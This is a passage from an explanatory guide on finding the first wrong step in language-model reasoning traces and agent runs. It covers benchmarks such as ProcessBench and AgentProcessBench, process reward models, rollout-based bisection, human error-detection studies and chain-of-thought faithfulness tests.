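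Zheng and colleagues described four typical kinds of error to their annotators. A step may contain a mathematical error, such as a miscalculation, or a logical one, such as an unwarranted assumption. It may also misapply a concept, or be incomplete, leaving out a condition or justification that the solution needs. Incomplete steps are probably the easiest to miss, because every statement in them can be true.

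Solutions with correct final answers can still contain wrong steps, so they are worth searching too. The annotators found a wrong step in 3.5% of such solutions for GSM8K (grade-school problems), 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench, and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. The last two are sets of olympiad-level problems. The solutions came from Qwen and Llama models from 2024, so the shares for current models may be quite different.

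### Detours and corrected mistakes

The prefix rule assumes that a model never retracts a step, but reasoning models often do. "Suppose *x* is 4" is an assumption, not an error, even if the model soon finds a contradiction and drops it. A miscalculation that the model catches two sentences later is an error, but it may not affect the final answer.

Researchers have handled these cases differently. In *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026), annotators marked errors even if the model later corrected them. Jia and colleagues propose removing whatever the model has retracted and judging only the remaining statements. They represent the reasoning as a graph, with an arrow from each statement to the statements derived from it. The graph contains an error if some statement is false or does not follow from the statements that point to it. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues,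 2026) gives agents' reasonable but unproductive exploration a separate neutral label.

Which step counts as the first wrong one depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know why an answer is wrong needs the first error that the model never corrected. Someone measuring how often a model makes mistakes should count the corrected errors too. Recording both positions takes little extra work. Suppose a model writes 7 × 8 = 54 at step 3, corrects it to 56 at step 5 and drops a minus sign at step 9. The first wrong step is 3 and the first uncorrected one is 9. But a correction only counts if the model also redoes every step that depended on the mistake. If step 4 had used the 54 and the model never redid that step, the error from step 3 would still be in the trace.

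Automatic judges often confuse detours with errors. In *GPRM*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tested a judge that saw the trace only up to the step in question. It located the first error in 49.2% of cases, picked the wrong step in 37.6% and missed the error in the rest. When the judge also saw the later steps, it picked the wrong step in only 15.7%. The researchers attribute much of this improvement to detours that looked wrong until later steps justified them. A person marking steps has the same reason to read the whole trace first.

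### Checking steps mechanically

If the model follows a known algorithm, a program can check its steps. The simplest method is to run the algorithm, print the correct scratchpad and find the first line that differs. Another is to apply the algorithm's rule to each line the model wrote and check whether the next line follows. On the failed sum, comparison with the correct scratchpad flags every line from the second onward, while the line-by-line check flags only the second, because each later line follows correctly from the one before. The line-by-line check can therefore find a separate mistake further down.

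Either check takes almost no compute. They typically fail by flagging something harmless as an error, like the variable names that didn't match the scoring rule in the Python test by Nye and colleagues. Comparing a model's steps with one correct scratchpad also rejects different but valid routes. Synthetic word problems such as iGSM allow similar checks because their solutions have a fixed structure.

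Ordinary prose first has to be converted into a more structured form. Chen and colleagues built a pipeline for this, part of a tool called ReasonDiag, that splits a trace into sentences and uses a language model to sort them by function, such as planning, recalling a fact or computing. The pipeline sets aside sentences with nothing to check, such as "Let us consider this approach". For each remaining sentence, the language model lists the earlier sentences it relies on. These links form a premise tree.

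A program called Loki then checks factual claims by breaking each one into simple queries, searching the web and collecting evidence for and against it. To check the logic, a language model translates the sentence and its premises into formulas, and Z3, a program that determines whether a set of logical constraints can all hold at once, tests whether the sentence follows from the premises.

Chen and colleagues use the example of calculating how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025. The trace gives the launch year as 1992 and subtracts it from 2025. The subtraction follows from its premise, so the logic check finds no error. The fact search should catch the wrong date, since the telescope launched in 1990. The premise tree then connects the wrong date to the subtraction and the answer.

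To measure the pipeline's accuracy, Chen and colleagues had people label the 1,171 checkable sentences in 13 long traces. They compared the pipeline with two prompts that simply asked GPT-5 to find the errors. Recall is the share of wrong sentences that a method flags.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonDiag | 0.306 | 0.801 | 0.386 |
| GPT-5, yes-or-no verdict on each sentence | 0.432 | 0.658 | 0.470 |
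| GPT-5, prompt adapted from judging whole sections | 0.051 | 0.041 | 0.044 |

The pipeline found four fifths of the errors, but about seven in ten of its flags were false alarms. This is partly by design, because the pipeline flags a claim as false when web sources conflict or when it finds none, and Z3 rejects any step that relies on an unstated assumption, as most ordinary prose does. Chen and colleagues argue that readers can check a false alarm quickly but may have to reread the whole trace if the pipeline misses an error. However, one GPT-5 prompt had a higher F1 score, which combines precision and recall, without using web searches or formulas. The test covered all wrong sentences and did not measure how often each method found the first one.

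The pipeline also takes a lot of computation. The 13 traces averaged 156 sentences each, and many sentences need several model calls and a web search. The translation can introduce errors too. If the language model leaves a premise out of the tree, a good step that relies on it will seem unsupported.

### Expert annotation

Researchers still measure automatic methods against human labels. The first large collection was PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2023. It has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 model-written solutions to MATH problems. The labels are 1, 0 and −1, and developers who train on them usually treat only −1 as an error. In the project's second phase, the test solutions stop at the first wrong step. PRM800K led to much research on models that score steps, but Zheng and colleagues counted only 90 complete solutions in it that could be used to test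 error finding, all from one model.

Zheng and colleagues built ProcessBench to fill this gap. Some of the models they used put a blank line after almost every sentence, and others ran several arguments together in one paragraph, so they had a language model move the paragraph breaks so that each paragraph held one complete step. They then recruited annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics, all of whom had to pass an exam.

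The work was hard even for these experts. They hesitated whenever they weren't sure how to solve the problem, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. Three experts read each trace. If they disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth joined, until three gave the same answer. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of the traces, almost all because no three of the five experts agreed.

Among the traces that Zheng and colleagues kept, the first three readers all agreed on 95.9% of the correct solutions to grade-school problems but only 47.8% of the faulty solutions to the harder Omni-MATH problems. These figures overstate how often experts agree because they leave out the discarded traces. The discarded traces may also have been the hardest, which would make the finished benchmark easier than real work.

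Each label therefore requires at least three expert readings, which is practical for a benchmark but rarely for everyday debugging. Annotators read faster with a reference solution, but they may mark a step as wrong merely because it differs from the reference. Zheng and colleagues warn that some labels may still be wrong, especially on the hardest problems.

### Critics and process reward models

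A critic is a language model prompted to judge written steps. It usually reads the question and the numbered steps, then gives the number of the first wrong one. A process reward model scores every step, and the software reports the first one whose score falls below a threshold. Many process reward models score the whole trace in a single pass. A critic takes more compute because it writes out its own reasoning, but it can also explain what is wrong.

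ProcessBench tests both on 3,400 solutions written by 12 models. The judge must name the first wrong step or declare the solution correct. If *a* is its accuracy on faulty solutions and *b* its accuracy on correct ones, its score is their harmonic mean,

F1 = 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*).

The formula penalizes a judge that approves everything. On the grade-school problems, one small Qwen model passed every correct solution but found the error in only 15.5% of the faulty ones, for an F1 of 26.8. (The F1 in the ReasonDiag comparison combines precision and recall, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable.)

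The table shows a selection of scores. GPRM is from November 2026 and the other judges are from 2024 or earlier.

| Judge | Type | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-7B | Process reward model, labels from rollouts | 47.9 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Process reward model, human labels | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o | Critic | 79.2 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
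| QwQ-32B-Preview | Critic that reasons first | 88.0 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| GPRM-14B | Process reward model that writes an analysis | 74.7 | 75.3 | 75.8 |
| o1-mini | Critic that reasons first | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

GPRM-14B scored higher than every other process reward model in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, but well below o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024. The critics in that comparison are all from 2024, so leading models of late 2026 would presumably do better than o1-mini. Reasoning models probably have an advantage because they can redo a calculation before judging it.

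GPRM gets some of this advantage by writing an analysis of each step before giving a verdict. Its input is the question, all the steps, and its verdicts on the earlier ones. The analysis covers whether the current step agrees with what came before, whether later steps make reasonable use of it, whether it helps answer the question, and whether it is correct in itself. Including the earlier verdicts makes GPRM's judgments more consistent, but a mistaken verdict could lead to mistakes on later steps.

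Human labels are expensive, so several groups have tried to do without them. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, use the probabilities that an ordinary language model assigns to a plus or minus sign after each step. For each position *j*, the score for an error starting there is

*S*(*j*) = log *p*⁻(*j*) + Σ log *p*⁺(*t*), summed over all *t* < *j*.

Here *p*⁻ and *p*⁺ are the probabilities of a minus and a plus. Suppose the model's values of *p*⁺ after steps 1 to 4 are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5. The score for a first error at step 3 is then the logarithm of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.576. The corresponding product is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for a first error at step 2 and 0.072 for no error, so step 3 is the best guess.

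Choosing the best position in this way gave F1 scores from 49.8 on the grade-school problems to 26.6 on Omni-MATH. Gadetsky and colleagues then scored many traces together and trained a process reward model to find the positions with the best joint score, which raised the results to 58.3 and 39.8. Training took about 5.5 hours on eight graphics processors, compared with 4.25 hours for the same model trained on human labels. The method removes the annotation cost, but they acknowledge that the model may be worse at locating errors than the best supervised models. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) similarly found that the strongest model in its ProcessBench comparison had the most step-level supervision.

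Many process reward models do much worse on problems harder than those in their training data. Skywork-PRM-7B, for example, scored 70.8 on the grade-school problems and 21.0 on Omni-MATH. Many judges are also too lenient. In *Stepwise Think-Critique*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to criticize each of its steps as it wrote them. The model accepted 89.8% of its right final answers but rejected only 42.6% of its wrong ones. They also report an F1 of 67.4% for its verdicts on single steps, but another language model produced the labels for that test.

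Outside mathematics, a model can instead be biased toward finding errors in correct traces. Jia and colleagues trained a model with step labels on questions from 14 fields, including law, health and physics. It found the first error in 77.1% of the faulty traces but marked only 36.4% of the correct ones as free of errors.

Comparing several attempts at the same problem can also expose errors. *ExComm* (2026) ran four agents in parallel and found that 71.5% of their intermediate mistakes on competition mathematics contradicted another agent's belief at the same point, as did 67.0% on GAIA, a set of research tasks for assistants. An inspector can sample a few extra traces and check the steps where they disagree about an intermediate fact. A disagreement shows only that at least one trace is wrong. The method also misses mistakes that all the traces share, which made up 5.6% of mistakes on competition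 mathematics and 13.6% on GAIA. Critic models classified the mistakes, so these percentages depend on their judgment.

### Following the prefix value

An inspector can also locate an error without judging any step, by having a model continue the trace from different points and counting how often it gets the right answer. A rollout is one such fresh continuation. The prefix value after step *t* is the probability that a rollout from there ends in a chosen answer *a*, usually the correct one:

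*V*(*t*) = P(final answer = *a* | question, *s*₁, …, *s*ₜ).

If *k* of *N* rollouts end in *a*, the estimate is *k*/*N*. In an example from *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024), two of three rollouts end in *a*, so the estimate is 0.67.

The method assumes that the value stays fairly high until the first wrong step, then falls and stays low. If so, the inspector can use bisection instead of testing every prefix. Each test checks the middle prefix and rules out half of the remaining steps. In the 2024 paper's illustration, three tests are enough to find an error at step 7.

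In a made-up example, a 16-step trace ends in a wrong answer to a question that the model gets right about half the time. Each probe uses 50 rollouts.

| Prefix ends after | Correct rollouts | Estimated value | Steps still under suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 8 | 26 | 0.52 | 9 to 16 |
| Step 12 | 2 | 0.04 | 9 to 12 |
| Step 10 | 24 | 0.48 | 11 and 12 |
| Step 11 | 3 | 0.06 | 11 |

The value drops from step 10 to step 11, so step 11 is the suspected first error. The search took four probes (200 rollouts) instead of 16 (800 rollouts). Doubling the length of the trace would add only one probe.

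The estimates are uncertain because the rollouts are random. The standard error, a measure of how far an estimate typically lies from the true value, is

√(*V*(1 − *V*) / *N*).

For a value of one half and 50 rollouts, the standard error is about 0.07. A fall from 0.48 to 0.06 is therefore far too large to be chance. A fall from 0.5 to 0.4 could easily be noise, and detecting it at two standard errors would take about 200 rollouts per prefix. In bisection, one misleading probe also sends the rest of the search into the wrong half.

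The search can also stop at an error that the model later corrected. Suppose the model makes a slip at step 7, corrects it at step 9, and then at step 11 makes the mistake that leads to the wrong answer. If the search first tests step 8 and most rollouts from there don't correct the slip, the value is low, so the search moves to the earlier half and ends at step 7. If the model had corrected the slip by step 8, the same search would have passed over it and found step 11. To guard against this, the inspector can test one or two later prefixes after the search. If the value has risen again, the model recovered, and the search should resume from there.

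The value can also fall without an error, because a valid step may commit the model to a method it usually gets wrong. It may stay high after an error if the model goes back to the question and recalculates. Jia and colleagues object that a rollout score reflects how well later steps go rather than whether the step is correct. Zheng and colleagues point out that the result also depends on which model writes the rollouts. A strong model may recover from an error and so hide it, while a weak one may fail even from a correct prefix.

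These problems may help explain why process reward models that learned from rollout labels score low on ProcessBench. When Jia and colleagues trained several such models from the same 7-billion-parameter base, two standard versions averaged 27.8 and 30.8. A model that learned only from whether each final answer was right reached 40.2. The models trained on rollout labels learned from rough estimates, often based on 16 or fewer rollouts per prefix, so a direct search that uses 50 per prefix should be more accurate.

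The search also needs the raw trace and a model that can continue from the middle of it, which usually means an open-weight model. It works most directly when the correct answer is known. Otherwise, one can track the value of the wrong answer and look for where it rises. The model must also solve the problem some of the time, because a value that starts near zero can't fall enough to show where the error occurred.

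### Agent runs

An agent's actions can have effects outside the text, so an agent that has emailed the wrong person or deleted a file can't undo the mistake by writing "wait" and revising its reasoning. These effects also make rollouts harder, because continuing from step 8 requires restoring the files, accounts and web pages to their state at that step. That is possible in a test environment but often not in real use.

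Fan and colleagues collected 1,000 agent runs for AgentProcessBench. Five models carried out 200 tasks that involved answering questions from documents, doing web research, calling software functions and serving customers under a company's rules. People labeled all 8,509 steps. A step gets +1 if it is correct and advances the task, 0 if it is reasonable but makes little difference, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful. For example, calling a valid web address that is down gets 0, but repeating the failed call unchanged usually gets −1.

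The labels follow an error-propagation rule. After a wrong step, every step that depends on it also gets −1 until the agent explicitly corrects the mistake or moves on to a part of the task that doesn't rely on it. The prompt for automatic judges also allows a 0 for a false statement that nothing later relies on. Judges must score each step by what the agent could have known at the time. This makes the scoring fair, but it excludes the later evidence that helped GPRM recognize useful detours.

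Two annotators labeled each run independently and agreed on 89.1% of the steps. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance (about 53% here), was 0.767, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. The annotators had seen labels suggested by three language models, which may have made them agree more often. When a separate group relabeled 100 runs without the suggestions, they matched the original labels on 84.1% of the steps, so any such effect was probably modest. The propagation rule may also make agreement across all steps higher than agreement on the first error alone, because two people who agree on an early error will then agree on many of the steps after it.

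Automatic judges are less accurate at finding the first error than at labeling individual steps. Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning turned on did best of the 20 models that Fan and colleagues tested, matching the human label on 81.6% of steps. But it identified the first wrong step, or correctly reported that there was none, in only 65.8% of runs. GPT-5.2 with reasoning scored 57.5%, and the best open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, scored 52.0%. On the longest quarter of the runs, the models' first-error accuracy fell by 10.8 to 21.7 percentage points. The models also tended to label steps +1, and they had particular trouble with neutral steps, whose usefulness often becomes clear only later.

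The position of the first error depends on the task. In document questions and web research, it was often in the first step, for example a badly formed tool call. In customer service, it tended to come late, when the agent broke a company rule or misunderstood a new request. The share of correct steps doesn't measure an agent's skill well, because a weak model that stops early has fewer chances to make errors. The smallest model in the collection had the lowest success rate but a fairly high share of correct steps.

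Developers debugging a failed run often want to find the decisive error, which *FALAT* (2026) defines as an error whose correction would fix the final outcome. This need not be the first wrong step. For example, an agent might misread a date at step 3 but never use it, then fail because it books the wrong flight at step 9. When several agents work together, developers also want to know which one was responsible. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that identifying the right agent is easier than identifying the right step, because the same agent may act many times.

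Locating the decisive step in a long log is still difficult. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes three strategies from the Who&When benchmark: showing a judge the whole log at once, going through it step by step, and bisecting it. Even leading models had poor step-level accuracy with these strategies. Zhang and colleagues report similar results on another set of failed runs. GPT-4.1 located the earliest error in 28.0% of cases when asked directly and in 18.7% when it used bisection. Their own GPRM-14B located it in 54.0% of cases, although it was trained only on mathematics.

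Several newer methods first map which steps depend on which. *DeFA* (2026) builds a graph of how the failure spread and has a language model choose the step that caused it. In one run, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12, another used it to compare two rankings at step 16, and step 19 reported the resulting count, so the graph links 12 → 16 → 19. For each candidate step, the model considers whether the agent could have acted correctly at that point and whether doing so would have made the run succeed. Here the model chose step 16, as the human annotators had. *FALAT* also searches along dependencies, then rechecks the steps around its first choice in case one of them is the real cause. Another system, AgentRx, has a language model write conditions that a correct run should meet, checks every step against them, and passes the list of violations to a judge.

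Other researchers avoid asking a judge to read the log. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) scores every action and treats the lowest-scoring one as the decisive error, a choice it tested on 184 failed runs. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) aims to learn from failed runs without step labels, because such labels are expensive and often ambiguous, and identifying the decisive step may require considerable knowledge of the task's field. *DeFA*'s conclusion that a different action would have rescued a run is also a language model's prediction, and confirming it would require rerunning the agent from that step.

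## How well people find errors in written steps

Even with reference solutions, the experts who labeled ProcessBench often disagreed about where the first error was. Most people who read a model's steps have less training and no reference solution. A few recent studies have measured how often ordinary readers find an error that researchers planted, and whether the layout of the steps affects how often they find it.

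### The same steps in four layouts

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested 125 students at two US universities on worked solutions to grade-school math problems from GSM8K. Each solution had four to seven steps. Each student saw ten solutions in one of four randomly assigned layouts. One solution was correct, and the other nine each contained a planted error of a different type. Students marked each solution correct or incorrect and, if incorrect, typed in which step was wrong. They had no time limit.

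One of the problems asks for the area in square feet of a bathroom that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. In the plain-text layout, the student reads that the width is 60 inches, or 5 feet, and the length is 120 inches, or 10 feet, so the area is 50 square feet. The highlighted layout shows these steps one at a time, with buttons for moving back and forth. The code layout turns each step into a line that sets or updates a variable. In the graph layout, each quantity is a node, and lines run from "5 feet" and "10 feet" to "50 square feet". All three interactive layouts keep the problem and a summary of its numbers on the left of the screen and give each variable its own color.

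| Layout | Solutions judged correctly | Wrong step located | Mean time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| Highlighted steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

The scores in the first column are less impressive than they look, because nine of every ten solutions were wrong. A student who marked every solution "incorrect" without reading it would have scored 90%, higher than the score for any layout. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance, but they worried that the 18 solutions per student needed for a balanced set would cause fatigue. The second column is more informative, because someone who picked a step at random would be right only 14% to 25% of the time.

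The first column allows a rough estimate of how many errors the students missed. With plain text, they judged 7.35 of the ten solutions correctly on average. They caught 6.35 of the nine errors (71%) if every student recognized the one correct solution, and 7.35 (82%) if none did. So they missed between 18% and 29% of the errors, in problems meant for children. The study provides little evidence about false alarms, since each student saw only one correct solution.

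Zhou and colleagues report the same result, *H*(3) = 13.12 with *p* = 0.004, for their tests of whether the four layouts differed in accuracy, localization and time. Three different outcomes would almost never give the same value, so at least two of these are probably copying mistakes. The comparisons between pairs of layouts have their own values and look more usable. Students located the wrong step significantly more often with each interactive layout than with plain text, and the evidence was strongest for the graph (*p* < 0.001). No pair of layouts differed significantly in time. Individual times varied so much (the standard deviations were around 40 seconds) that a seven-second gap means little.

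The three interactive layouts did not differ significantly in how well students judged the solutions. The graph may therefore matter less than the features all three share, such as the problem summary and the colors, but the study can't separate their effects.

### Six ways of asking for the steps

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, got a less encouraging result for structure. They had GPT-5 answer arithmetic, factual and logic questions under six prompting methods, each of which organizes the text differently. "Plan first", for example, has the model write a plan and then carry it out, while "subproblems" has it split the question into smaller ones and answer them in order. The texts averaged about four steps.

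Fifty people took part in the study by Lim and colleagues. In the error-finding task, each person read all six texts for one problem, in random order. Some of the texts contained a planted error. For each text, the person picked the step they thought was wrong or answered "no error" or "I cannot determine". Lim and colleagues report their main results as percentages, but the counts behind them are small.

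| Format | False alarms on correct texts | Right step, among readers who named one | Right step, among all readings of faulty texts | Votes for most helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 3 of 24 | 15 of 25 | 15 of 26 | 3 |
| Plain chain of thought | 2 of 26 | 21 of 22 | 21 of 24 | 11 |
| Majority vote over several chains | 13 of 104 | 30 of 41 | 30 of 46 | 0 |
| Plan first | 5 of 26 | 12 of 21 | 12 of 24 | 13 |
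| Subproblems | 5 of 24 | 19 of 21 | 19 of 26 | 11 |
| Reused solution template | 4 of 23 | 12 of 23 | 12 of 27 | 7 |

Localization was 95.5% with the plain chain of thought and 57.1% with the plan-first format. False alarm rates were 7.7% and 19.2%, respectively, a difference of three responses. If the two formats were equally likely to cause false alarms, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 40% of the time. Readers' preference for the plan-first format was similarly weak, at 13 votes to 11.

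The evidence for a gap in locating errors is stronger. Even counting the readers who named no step, 88% found the error in the plain chain and 50% in the plan-first text, and a gap this large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. But Lim and colleagues planted errors in only six texts for each of these two formats, so about four people read each one. Two or three texts with hard-to-locate errors could account for most of the difference.

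The task was also easier than ordinary reading, because someone who has just read a correct solution to a problem can compare the next solution with it. That may be why readers noticed something wrong in 163 of the 173 readings of faulty texts, whatever the format.

Zhou and colleagues found that structure helped and Lim and colleagues found that it often hurt, but the two studies changed different things. Zhou and colleagues rearranged one solution on the screen. Lim and colleagues compared texts from different prompts. The texts therefore differed in length, wording and detail as well as structure, which they list as a limitation. A plan-first text also gives the reader more to check, because the plan could be wrong, or the model could have carried out a good plan badly. The plain chain of thought in Lim and colleagues' study was already divided into a few short steps, so it had some of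 the advantages of a clear layout.

I expect both results to hold up in some form. Showing the same steps more clearly probably helps people find errors, but asking the model for a more elaborate text may not.

### The errors that readers miss

Zhou and colleagues found no significant difference between layouts for any of their nine error types. Each student saw only one example of each type, so the study could have detected only large differences.

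*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives clearer evidence on which errors people overlook. The researchers showed each of 800 crowd workers one explanation in which a model reasoned about whether the behavior in a picture and caption was morally acceptable. Some explanations had no errors. In others, the researchers had removed a necessary premise or step, added a contradiction, or invented a detail. Readers reported whether they saw an error and then rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

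| Explanation | Readers who reported an error | Mean trust |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |

About 60% of readers missed the omissions. Readers can see a contradiction or an invented detail on the page, but to notice an omission they have to know what should have been there. Park and colleagues add that some readers may have thought the missing step too obvious to need stating. Omissions were also the most common error when the researchers had GPT-5.2 classify explanations that six models had written without planted errors.

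Readers who missed an error trusted the system almost as much as they did when explanations had no errors. Their average trust was 3.12, compared with 1.99 among readers who noticed the error. People who agreed with the model's verdict also reported fewer errors, but the correlation was weak (−0.29) and the causation could run in either direction, since noticing an error is a good reason to disagree.

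Confident wording made readers report fewer errors. Park and colleagues varied only the markers of certainty, such as "might" and "definitely". Readers reported errors in 50.4% of hedged explanations, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones, while their trust hardly changed. The effect was largest for omissions. The percentages appear to include explanations without errors, where any report is a false alarm. Confident wording may therefore partly make people less inclined to report anything, rather than worse at telling good reasoning from bad.

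Moral judgments are hard to check because readers have no calculation to redo and often no agreed answer to compare with. Crowd workers who read one explanation each may also skim. The 39.4% figure therefore shouldn't be applied to mathematics, though the order of difficulty seems more likely to carry over.

Lim and colleagues found a hint of over-reliance too. Readers were poor at finding errors in the plan-first format, yet they gave it the highest average of the six formats, 2.64, on a scale from 1 ("I would definitely verify it") to 5 ("I would not verify it"). The difference is small, though, since the plain chain of thought averaged 2.44.

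### Long traces and natural errors

The results so far come from short texts, usually with one planted error. A raw trace from a reasoning model can run to hundreds of steps, and its errors occur naturally rather than being planted for easy study.

Before building ReasonDiag, Chen and colleagues surveyed nine experienced users and had them look for errors in an example trace. Several found it too long and repetitive to keep in mind, and wanted a summary. Four said they couldn't connect premises to conclusions when the model branched or went back and corrected itself. With no built-in check, they searched the web or relied on what they already knew. They also started in different places. One read the plan first, another looked for key assumptions, and a third looked for repetition as a sign that the model was struggling.

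ReasonDiag's display is meant to address these complaints. A timeline shows every step, and arcs run from each suspected error to the later steps that depend on it. A second view groups the steps into sections with short summaries and draws lines from premises to conclusions. Clicking a flagged step shows the evidence against it, and the original text stays available alongside.

Chen and colleagues then interviewed 16 people who used the tool on two traces. One participant, a mathematics student who knew little about AI, had to diagnose a 97-step calculation. She selected the final answer, followed the red links back to the earliest error and compared that step with its premises. The model had needed to borrow one from the thousands column but never reduced the digit there. This error is the subtraction equivalent of a lost carry, and it occurred naturally rather than being planted.

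Participants rated the tool 6.25 out of 7 on average for locating wrong steps. This rating reflects their opinion rather than their accuracy, and the study had no comparison group reading plain text. Some participants found the display hard to read when many lines crossed. They diagnosed factual errors quickly when the tool showed the evidence, but logical errors took longer, because finding a suspicious step is easier than explaining what is wrong with it. Lim and colleagues found something similar. Readers in their study picked the right step 109 times, but also chose the matching error type in only 43 of those cases.

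None of these studies measured how accurately unaided people find natural errors in long traces, but there are several reasons to expect lower accuracy than on short texts.

One is simple arithmetic. Readers of plain chains of thought in the study by Lim and colleagues raised a false alarm on 7.7% of correct texts, which works out at about 2% per step. If that rate stayed the same over a correct trace of 150 steps, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

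1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95.

A reader who checks every step of a long trace should expect to suspect errors in some correct steps. The number would depend on how carefully they read and how the trace is divided into steps.

A long trace may contain several natural errors, some of which the model later corrects. When a model makes its own mistake, it usually builds on it, so the later steps agree with it, whereas a planted error may clash with the correct steps around it. The readers in these experiments also knew that they were looking for errors, while someone who just wants an answer may not look for them at all.

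Expertise probably helps, but none of these studies compared experts with beginners. The students Zhou and colleagues tested could easily have solved the problems themselves, yet they located only about two thirds of the errors when reading plain text. This result and the disagreements among the ProcessBench experts suggest that the task isn't easy even for people who know the subject. A reader who couldn't solve the problem is likely to do worse than either group.

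It's less clear whether a better layout helps more or less when the trace is long. A long trace has more to organize, but a graph of 150 nodes can be as tiring to read as the text it replaces.

### Reading practices

The evidence supports changing the layout of the written steps without changing the words. An inspector can number the steps, keep the question and its quantities in view, and mark each quantity in the same color wherever it appears. For a short calculation, drawing the links between quantities may also help. Asking a model to rewrite the steps more tidily is riskier because the rewrite, like a summary, can hide the error.

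It also helps to require readers to name the wrong step. In the study by Lim and colleagues, readers flagged a problem in 94% of their readings of faulty texts but picked the right step in only 63%. A suspicion of an error is a reason to keep looking, and the reader should be able to write down which step is wrong and what it should have been.

*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) points out that a mistaken step can seem plausible until its consequences look wrong. The inspector should therefore check each premise the suspect step uses, then the premises behind those, until everything earlier checks out. Automatic warnings can also stem from earlier ones. Chen and colleagues found that 44% of their detector's false alarms came from errors it had wrongly identified in earlier steps, so checking the earliest warning in a cluster may clear many of the later ones.

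Omissions probably deserve a separate reading, in which the inspector checks whether the trace has established what each step depends on. The evidence comes from models rather than people. When Park and colleagues asked a model in general terms whether an explanation contained an error, it found 31% of the omissions. When they gave it a list of error types to look for, it found 79%, with false alarms unchanged at 20%. A prompt aimed only at omissions raised detection to 90% but false alarms to 50%. People may respond the same way, in which case many of the gaps found in a separate reading would be false alarms.

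Tone is a poor guide to which claims need checking, but a change of tone can help a reader spot an unchecked one. In the second trace in the ReasonDiag interviews, DeepSeek-R1 worked on a question about baseball statistics from 1977. It first gave a figure and said it wasn't sure, then later used the same figure as fact without having checked it. A reader who starts at the confident sentence will miss the earlier doubt, so it is better to find where a claim first appears and check it there.

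Park and colleagues suggest that disagreeing with the model's answer could prompt an inspector to examine the reasoning more closely, though they haven't tested this. The rule would take little effort to apply, but an inspector who relied on it alone would never closely examine the reasoning behind wrong answers they agreed with. If the answer matters, the inspector should read the reasoning just as closely when the answer looks right.

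## Testing whether a written step affected the answer

The first wrong step in a failed trace is not always what made the answer wrong. Suppose a model adding 29 and 57 writes "9 plus 7 is 15, write 6, carry 1; 2 plus 5 plus 1 is 9; the answer is 96". The first error is the 15, but the 6 and the carried 1 are both correct. The answer is wrong because the model then added 2, 5 and 1 to get 9 instead of 8, so changing only the 15 to 16 would leave the answer at 96. A model may also recover from an error without mentioning it, or its answer may have been determined before it wrote the wrong step.

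An inspector can test whether a written step affected the answer by changing the text and seeing whether the answer changes. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the two tests that take the least computation, cutting the trace short and planting an error in it. Replacing a stated value takes about as much computation as planting an error, but someone must be able to work out what should follow from the new value. Resampling, which takes the most computation, has the model continue the trace many times from before and after a step. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) did this for each sentence of a trace to find the few that most influence the rest.

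### Cutting the trace short

The inspector stops the trace after a chosen step and makes the model answer immediately. If the answer matches the one the model gave after the full trace, the remaining steps probably didn't change the outcome.

Lanham and colleagues used a 175-billion-parameter assistant model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The chains of thought averaged four sentences, and the researchers cut each one off before the first sentence and after every sentence. The third and fourth columns below give the share of cases where the answer changed from the original, averaged over the length of the chain.

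| Questions | Accuracy without and with steps | Changed after a cut | Changed after a planted mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28%, 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42%, 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71%, 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96%, 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On the easy science questions, the model nearly always had its answer before it wrote anything, so a wrong sentence in its steps probably didn't affect the answer. On LogiQA, the steps often changed the answer but hardly improved accuracy.

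*LIFT* (2025) uses a finer version of the test, based on the probability of the answer *a* to question *q*. For step *i* of a trace with steps *r*₁ to *r*ₙ, the score is

*s*ᵢ = log *p*(*a* | *q*, *r*₁, …, *r*ₙ) − log *p*(*a* | *q*, *r*₁, …, *r*ᵢ₋₁).

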